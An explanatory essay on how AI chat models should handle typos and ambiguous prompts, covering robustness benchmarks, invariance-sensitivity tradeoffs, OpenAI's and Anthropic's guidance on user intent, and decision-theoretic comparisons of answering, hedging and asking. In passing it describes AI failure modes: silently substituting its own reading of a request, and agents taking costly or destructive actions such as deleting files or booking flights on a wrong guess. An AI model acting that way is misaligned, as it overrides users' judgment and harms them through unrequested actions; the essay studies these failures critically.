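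A visible correction is better than a silent one because the user can reject it. *BrokenMath* (2025), which gives models theorems altered to be false, makes this distinction in its marking. A reply gets the best mark if it points out the false statement, corrects it and solves the corrected problem. A reply that solves the original problem without mentioning the error goes into a separate category, and one that neither mentions nor corrects the error counts as incorrect. The altered riddles could be marked in a similar way. A model that wrote "I assume you mean the riddle in which he leaves on Sunday" would still have misjudged the question, but the user would know which riddle it had answered.

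### When the error is the content

Sometimes the user wants the model to examine an error or leave it unchanged. Suppose someone writes "Pleese proofread this: I recieved your letter." A good reply ignores the first misspelling and reports the second. Both are ordinary typing errors, so the model can't tell them apart with a rule about which misspellings to correct. It has to recognize that the second is in the text the user wants proofread.

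Code with a bug is similar. If a user asks why a program crashes and one line contains `retrun`, a model that treats it as `return` may reply that the code looks fine. A good reply quotes the line and corrects it. If the user asked for a new feature instead, the model should still fix the bug and say so, because the user may need to make the same fix elsewhere.

A model should copy passwords, usernames, file names and web addresses exactly, even if they look misspelled. If a user asks for a settings file with the password "sunflowr88" and the model adds the missing "e", the user will be locked out. Some misspellings have become official. The part of a web request that names the previous page is called "Referer" because of a spelling mistake in the standard, so code that looks for "Referrer" won't find it.

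A quoted misspelling should usually stay too. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a threatening letter may need its exact spelling as evidence of who wrote it. A good reply keeps the quotation as written, perhaps with "[sic]" after the error, and uses normal spelling elsewhere.

These cases are a problem for any system that cleans up a prompt before answering it, as Singh and colleagues did with patients' accounts of their symptoms. Once the software has corrected a password or quotation, the model that writes the answer can't recover the original, so it would be safer to pass on both versions. Tests that add random typos to prompts also need to leave out passwords and proofreading tasks, because the typos change the right reply.

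### Testing in pairs

The equivalence tests sold by LatticeFlow and IBM check only whether a reply stays the same, so a model that answered "Canberra" to every question would get full marks. Catching such a model also requires edits that should change the reply.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method borrowed from software engineering. It includes two tests for edited inputs (described in the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the model's output, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the output in a particular way. With the question "What is the capital of Australia?", changing "What" to "Wat" is an invariance test. Changing "Australia" to "Austria" is a directional expectation test, which the model passes only if it changes its answer to Vienna. In a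 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who tested language software with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a related method in which experts on a benchmark make small edits to its questions, usually ones that change the correct answer. Each question and its edited versions form a set, and the model is consistent on a set only if it answers every question in it correctly. This is stricter than average accuracy. Suppose each set has a clean question, a version with a harmless typo, and a version with an edit that changes the answer, and a model gets 90%, 90% and 60% of these right. It gets all three right in at most 60% of sets, and in as few as 40% if no set contains more than one error.

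Doing well on edits that keep the answer the same doesn't guarantee doing well on edits that change it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes of the first kind to problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. On the altered riddles, Gemini did twice as well as GPT-5.4. The two tests differ in subject and settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone who had seen only the maths results would have expected GPT-5.4 to do better on the riddles too.

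### Whether ignoring typos makes a model miss real changes

It would be worse if improving one ability damaged the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens in image classifiers, which label pictures.

Their argument concerns training that makes a model keep its answer whenever an input changes by no more than some distance ε. For an input x, let ε* be the distance to the nearest input with a different correct answer:

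ε*(x) = min d(x, x′), over all x′ whose correct answer differs from that of x

If ε is at least ε*, the model will wrongly give the old answer to that nearest input. If ε is smaller, the training doesn't cover harmless changes larger than ε. When some harmless changes are larger than ε*, no choice of ε avoids both problems.

The number of edits to a prompt doesn't determine whether the answer should change. Deleting two letters from "What is the capital of Australia?" turns it into a question about Austria, while "Wat iz teh capital of Australia?" is three edits away and still asks the original question. A model that ignores up to three edits will answer "Canberra" to the question about Austria, and one that ignores fewer has no protection against the harmless typos.

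A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it placed every harmless change closer to the original input than every change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example.

They tested the argument on handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into what people read as a 5, while a model trained to resist such changes still answers 3. One model was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images after any change up to a set size. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit to try to turn each digit into another. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the correct label never changed. Models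 trained to resist larger changes did worse on images whose correct label had changed. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than a model that wasn't trained to resist changes.

The effect also appears in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then used synonym attacks to try to change its answer when the correct answer stayed the same, and antonym attacks to try to keep its answer the same when the correct one changed.

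| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| With random synonyms | 11% | 63% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% |

Training on synonyms alone made BERT more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. After training on both synonyms and antonyms, it resisted both attacks better than after ordinary training, though synonym attacks succeeded more often than after training on synonyms alone. The figures are approximate because the substitutions were automatic, so some synonyms change the meaning and some antonyms don't affect the answer. But they suggest that developers can avoid much of this tradeoff by including examples where the answer should change.

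This argument applies most directly to training that treats everything within a fixed distance of an input as the same, so it's less clear how far it carries over to chat models. Developers who train chat models for stability usually use paraphrases that a writer or another model has chosen to preserve the meaning. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained models on several phrasings of each task and reduced conflicts between the resulting updates. This nearly halved the variation between phrasings in some models, with little loss of accuracy. A chat model can also use context that a digit classifier lacks, such as an earlier mention of Sydney, and it can tell the user what it has assumed.

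The risk returns if some training examples have changed meaning. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model on several variations of a question without an answer key, using the model's most common answer as the target for all of them. If one variation accidentally turns "now" into "not", the training teaches the model to ignore the difference. A model can also score well on Sadrieh's measures of accuracy and stability and still miss a reversed instruction.

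The riddle results don't settle whether chat models face this trade-off, because the failures there probably have more to do with memorized riddles than with training to ignore typos. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did fairly well on both the altered riddles and the disguised maths problems. A direct experiment would train one copy of a chat model on misspelled prompts with unchanged answers, and a second copy on the same prompts plus real-word edits with new answers. If the first copy became worse than the untrained model at telling "now" from "not", the trade-off would be real for chat models too. The second copy would show whether developers can avoid it by including real-word edits in training.

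## Assistant guidelines: answer what the user meant, or ask

A model that suspects a typo but isn't sure can answer based on its best guess, cover more than one reading, or ask the user what they meant. The benchmarks discussed so far provide little evidence about which is best, and several would count a clarifying question as a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic address the choice in long public documents that they also use to train their models.

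### What the two companies want

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent as one of the five values around which the Spec is organized. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend.

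According to Mowshowitz's (2026) line-by-line review, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, cover all the possibilities where it can if a question is ambiguous, and ask for clarification as needed. OpenAI also warns that a model that reads instructions only literally fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own.

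An earlier version was more specific about typing mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" when the user's intent is unclear, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. For example, if a user forgets a "not", or contradicts themselves in a way that suggests a typo, the model should lean towards asking before it takes any potentially costly action. But it should also avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

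In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Changing an essay's arguments would be too liberal if the user asked for help with its flow, since they probably want the content left alone. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, so they suggest that Claude look for ways to avoid this, such as making its choices clear and reversible. They also want it to take special care before doing anything destructive.

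None of these rules covers an ordinary misspelling. OpenAI's 2025 passage about mistyping concerns actions with serious consequences, so it applies to a missing "not" in an instruction to delete files but not to "Austraia" in a geography question. Claude's constitution has no rule about typos, so Claude would have to work one out from the general principle. A question like "Wat is the capital of Australia?" probably doesn't need a rule. The harder problem is that the general principles don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers without asking.

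It's also unclear how well models follow these rules in practice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. But most of the Spec has nothing to do with misread prompts, so a good overall result wouldn't show that a model handles those well.

### How people read a sentence with a mistake in it

Psychologists have a theory of how a reader should deal with possible errors. The noisy-channel account treats a sentence as a signal that may have been damaged on the way, by a slip of the writer's or a lapse of the reader's attention. The reader sees the damaged version and infers the original. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* states this as a form of Bayes' rule, which for a prompt becomes:

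P(intended question | typed text) ∝ P(intended question) × P(typed text | intended question)

The first factor on the right, the prior, is how likely people are to ask that question. The second, the likelihood, is how likely someone who meant to ask it is to type this text. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the reader multiplies the two factors for each candidate question and divides each product by the sum of the products.

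Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested the theory in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*. They showed people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked a yes-or-no question to find out who they thought had received what. The literal meaning is that the candle received the daughter. A reader who thinks the daughter received the candle has assumed that the writer left out the word "to".

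"The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as absurd, but to make sense of it the reader has to assume that the writer added "to" by accident, which people were less willing to do. The theory predicts this because a writer can only leave out a word that was in the intended sentence but could insert any word in the language, so any particular insertion is less likely than any particular omission.

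People corrected absurd sentences more often when other sentences in the experiment contained obvious errors, and less often when many of the others were also absurd. Both results fit the formula, because a writer who makes many errors is more likely to have made one here, and a writer who often says absurd things is more likely to mean an absurd sentence.

The same reasoning applies to a real-word typo, such as "hypothyroidism" typed for "hyperthyroidism". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of people who ask what to eat with a thyroid condition mean the underactive kind and 25% the overactive kind, and that 1% of each group types the wrong word. The chance that a user who typed "hypo" meant "hyper" is then (0.25 × 0.01) / (0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01), or about 0.3%. If the rest of the message is so careless that a 5% error rate seems more realistic, the chance rises to 1.7%. That is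 still far too low to justify changing the word, but it makes a short explanation of the term more useful.

When asked who did what in a sentence like "The dog was bitten by the man", people often get it the wrong way round, and researchers still disagree about why. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes the dispute. On one view, people misread the sentence. On another, they read it correctly but go wrong afterwards because of the question they have to answer. The dispute matters less for chat models than for psychology, because the formula is still a good account of what a careful reader ought to conclude.

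### Whether language models read this way

Early evidence was encouraging. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on 20 sentences of the mother-and-candle kind. ChatGPT read 74% of the implausible sentences nonliterally. The share was 92% for those with a missing "to", which implies about 56% for those with an extra "to" if the two kinds were equally common. ChatGPT therefore showed the same asymmetry as people, but Vicuna, a smaller open model, did not.

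ChatGPT "corrected" 56% of the sentences that required the less likely kind of error. The experiment can't show whether that is too many, because the answer depends on what the writer meant, and no one meant anything by the test sentences. But a chat model that so often replaces a sentence with a more plausible one will sometimes misread an unusual request that the user typed correctly.

Later models seem to read more literally unless they are given a second task at the same time. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini on plausible and implausible sentences, either alone or together with an arithmetic task. With the arithmetic task, the models shifted towards the plausible reading and often wrongly answered "No" when asked whether an implausible sentence had its implausible meaning. A control that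 made the sentence task noisy, without adding a second task, had a smaller effect.

The experiment's interpretation of this as a move towards humanlike inference may be right, but for a user the effect looks more like a loss of attention. The sentences contained no typos, the models could read them correctly without the extra task, and that task gave them no information about what the writer meant. If the effect carries over to ordinary use, a model may be more likely to overlook an odd but deliberate word in a long, demanding prompt than in a short one.

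Language models can also supply the priors for the formula. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) deals with sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until the reader tries to work out what they mean. The researchers collected plausible corrections of these sentences from people. They took each correction's prior from a language model and assumed its likelihood falls exponentially with its edit distance from the original. The resulting probabilities helped predict how strongly each sentence fooled people.

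In this scheme, each additional edit makes a correction about 2.7 times less likely. That works well for comparing a correction that needs one edit with one that needs three, but it can't separate two corrections that need the same number of edits, such as "Australia" and "Austria" for "Austraia". To choose between those, the reader needs to know how often people drop a letter and how often they add one.

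### Answering, hedging or asking

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model receives "What is the capital of Austraia?" with no earlier conversation. Of the people who ask for the capital of one of these two countries, 80% want Australia's and 20% want Austria's. Dropping the L from "Australia" is somewhat more common than adding an A to "Austria", so the relative likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.4. The products are:

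- Australia: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Austria: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Dividing 0.48 by the sum, 0.56, gives a probability of 0.86 that the user meant Australia.

The best response also depends on how good or bad each reply would be for the user. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −2, because the user may believe it. An answer that covers both countries takes slightly longer to read, so it is worth 0.9 whichever country the user meant. A clarifying question is worth 0.5, since the user has to type again before getting the right answer. The table adds a fourth option, in which the model answers for Australia and states that assumption.

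| Reply | If the user meant Australia | If the user meant Austria | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 1 | −2 | 0.57 |
| "Canberra, assuming you mean Australia." | 0.98 | −0.2 | 0.81 |
| "Canberra for Australia, Vienna for Austria." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| "Do you mean Australia or Austria?" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Covering both countries is the best reply, and the only one in the table that gives every user the right capital straight away.

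The bare answer comes third, only just ahead of asking. If p is the probability that the guess is right, its value is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. It beats asking a question when p is above 83% and beats covering both countries when p is above 97%. For most typos, such as "Wat", p is well above 97%, so the user doesn't need to see two interpretations.

A small change in the probabilities can reverse the ranking of the two worst replies. If dropping and adding a letter are equally likely, as a plain count of edits implies, the probability of Australia falls to 0.80, the value of the bare answer falls to 0.40, and asking becomes better than guessing. A model's estimate of such probabilities will rarely be accurate to within six points, so the model shouldn't treat a close result as decisive. Covering both countries ranks first in either case, which is a good reason to prefer it when its drawback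 is so small.

Context can change the answer. If the user has just asked about hotels in Vienna, the prior for Austria might be 0.95. The products become 0.05 × 0.6 for Australia and 0.95 × 0.4 for Austria, so the probability of Austria is 0.93. Information from an old conversation deserves less weight, since someone who once planned a trip to Vienna can still be curious about Australia. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now tells its models not to overgeneralize from a user's history or let it override the details of a request.

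### When a wrong guess costs more

A model can easily cover both readings of a question with a one-word answer, but often can't when it acts on the user's behalf. If the user writes "Book me a flight to the capital of Austraia on Friday", the model can't sensibly book two flights. Suppose the right booking is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −20 because the ticket isn't refundable, and asking first is worth 0.5. If the model's preferred reading has a probability of 0.86, booking without asking has an expected value of about −2, so asking is clearly better. The model would need to be almost 98% sure before booking without asking became the better choice.

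A long task is a reason to ask, even if a mistake would do no lasting harm. Suppose the user wants a detailed report on the country's economy, worth 20 to them if it covers the right country and −2 if it covers the wrong one, because of the time wasted. A question still subtracts half a point, which was half the value of a one-word answer but is a small fraction of the report's value. Asking first is therefore worth 19.5, guessing about 16.9, and writing both reports perhaps 18 after the extra waiting and reading.

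This assumes the user is there to reply. If they have started the task and gone to lunch, a question may delay the work by an hour, which is the problem Askell and colleagues raise about autonomous work. The model could then ask its question, start on the work common to both readings, and leave the parts that depend on the answer until later.

Sometimes a safe action makes a question unnecessary. Suppose a user writes, "Clear out the archive, but do now delete the March invoices." The "but" suggests that "now" should be "not". Say wrongly deleting the invoices scores −100, wrongly keeping them scores −1, and either action scores 1 if it is what the user wanted. If q is the probability that the user meant "not", deleting has an expected score of 1 − 101q and keeping has an expected score of 2q − 1, so keeping is better whenever q is above about 2%. The model should clear the rest of the archive,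 leave the invoices alone and tell the user why.

OpenAI took this approach in the 2025 Spec, which told models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. Users couldn't override this rule at the time, but Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version lets them explicitly override the rule on side effects. That seems reasonable for users who are tired of confirming every step, but switching off the checks also removes their protection against their own typos.

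### Whether models ask, and whether users mind

Models have tended to ask clarifying questions too rarely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) suspect that this results from how developers collect human ratings. An answer looks more useful than a question to a rater who sees only the next reply. They instead simulated the rest of the conversation and rated each reply by how the conversation turned out. Models trained on these ratings asked more useful questions and gave answers that better matched what different users had meant.

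The same problem affects any test that scores a single reply. In the invented example, a clarifying question is worth 0.5 because the user gets a correct answer one message later. A reward model that scores the question without that later message may give it close to zero.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on bug descriptions with details removed. The agents could consult a simulated user who had the full description, and they did much better when they did so than when they worked alone. But they had trouble telling which descriptions were incomplete, so they couldn't be relied on to ask when they needed more information.

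A wrong guess can also affect a model's answers after the user has corrected it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models instructions in pieces, over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models got everything at once. One cause was that models attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on them after the user had supplied the facts. So telling a model "No, I meant Austria" may not fully correct the error, and the −0.2 in the table for a stated but wrong assumption may be too generous on a long task. The result also counts slightly against asking, since a question spreads the request over more messages.

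These experiments tested what are now old models on prompts with missing information, not misspellings. A missing detail is also easier to overlook than a strange word, which is visible on the page. The experiments don't measure how often a current model asks about "Austraia" or how often it asks about "Wat", which would be useful to know.

Users' reactions to a clarifying question depend on how good it is. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) studied people using a search engine that asked such questions. Good questions helped people find what they were looking for and made them more satisfied. Poor and even mediocre questions left them worse off than no questions at all. People may expect more conversation from a chat model than from a search engine, but a pointless question from either probably annoys them.

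For a typo, a good question lists the words the user might have meant. The user can answer "Do you mean Australia or Austria?" in one word. "Could you please rephrase your question?" makes them guess what was wrong, and if they haven't noticed the typo, they may send the same text again. The value of 0.5 in the example is about right for the first question and too high for the second.

### Correcting silently or saying so

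If a user asks for the capital of "Austraia" and the model answers "Canberra", it has corrected the prompt to "Australia" without telling the user that there was a choice. In OpenAI's terms, the model has privately decided what the user really wanted. A user who meant Austria may go away believing that its capital is Canberra.

Announcing every correction would be worse for most people. With the values in the table, a silent correction is better than a stated one once the model is about 99% sure, which it should be for nearly all misspellings. People who misspell a lot, such as users with dyslexia, would also see a remark about their spelling in almost every reply.

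The model can often show how it interpreted a corrupted question by restating the details in its answer, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", without remarking on the error. An explicit "assuming you mean" is more useful when the user could miss a misinterpretation, as with two drugs whose names differ by a letter.

Models that take actions need to be more open about their corrections to a prompt than models that only answer. A person reads an answer before relying on it, but may never look at the file an agent renamed or the address it sent a parcel to. In those cases the agent should list its corrections, even if it was almost certain they were right.

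A typo can also produce a false premise. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Why did Austria win the Ashes?" assumes something that never happened, but it is a sensible cricket question if "Austria" is a typo for "Australia". A model that only corrects the premise would explain that Austria has never played for the Ashes, which wouldn't help the user. The model should instead recognize the likely typo and answer for Australia, naming the country so that the user can correct a wrong guess.

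Correcting all prompts with a separate program before the chat model sees them, as some developers might prefer, can introduce errors into prompts that had none. When Wang and colleagues tried this in their study of noisy instructions, using ChatGPT-3.5 as the corrector, performance on clean prompts fell by up to 3.8%. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but the chat model still couldn't tell the user what had been changed.

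### Human readers as the standard

One objection to judging a reply by what the user meant is that nobody can measure intent. A tester can look up an answer key or the reply to the clean prompt, but may only be guessing at what the user meant.

For some prompts, testers can find out what the user meant by having people type their own questions at normal speed and asking them straight afterwards. Keyboard software can also record typos that people notice and fix, which gives both the corrupted text and the writer's own correction. Such data could replace the made-up likelihoods in the "Austraia" example. But it would miss some of the most important cases, because the typos that people notice aren't the ones that mislead a model.

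When the writer isn't available, a tester can use other people. Show the corrupted prompt, with any earlier conversation, to a group of readers who haven't seen the clean version, and have each of them write down the question they think the person wanted to ask. The shares of readers who choose each reading then stand in for the probabilities in Bayes' rule, and a reply's score is:

score = Σ (share of readers who chose reading k) × (value of the reply under reading k)

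If 17 of 20 readers think "Austraia" means Australia and three think it means Austria, the values in the table give "Canberra" alone a score of 0.55 and a reply with both capitals 0.90. If all 20 readers think it means Australia, "Canberra" alone gets full marks and a clarifying question gets only 0.5, so the formula penalizes asking about obvious typos.

Under this standard, the tester's original prompt has no special status, since the model never received it. A fairer test is whether the model does as well as attentive people would with the same information.

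A panel of twenty readers is too small to settle close cases. The margin of error on a share of 85% is about 16 points, so the panel couldn't distinguish a probability of 83%, above which guessing is better than asking, from one of 97%, above which guessing is also better than covering both countries. It can reliably separate prompts that everyone reads the same way from prompts that divide people, which is most of what a tester needs. To save money, the tester could recruit readers only for prompts on which several models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes the models share.

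The instructions to the readers also matter. People who are asked what a writer "really meant" will look for errors and may find some that aren't there. Psychologists dispute whether misreadings come from the sentence or from the question asked afterwards, which suggests that the task itself can shape the result. One precaution is to have half of the readers reply to the message as if a friend had sent it, and to infer from each reply how they read it. Another is to mix in unusual prompts with no errors, like the riddles without the trick, because a panel that "corrects" those is no better a standard than the models being judged.

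Readers also need to resemble the people the user would expect to understand the prompt. A nurse may recognize a misspelled drug name that means nothing to most people. Someone who teaches English to Japanese speakers will understand a learner's sentence that a monolingual reader finds ambiguous. If the panel lacks such people, it will classify some clear prompts as unclear, and the test will not count a model's failures on them.
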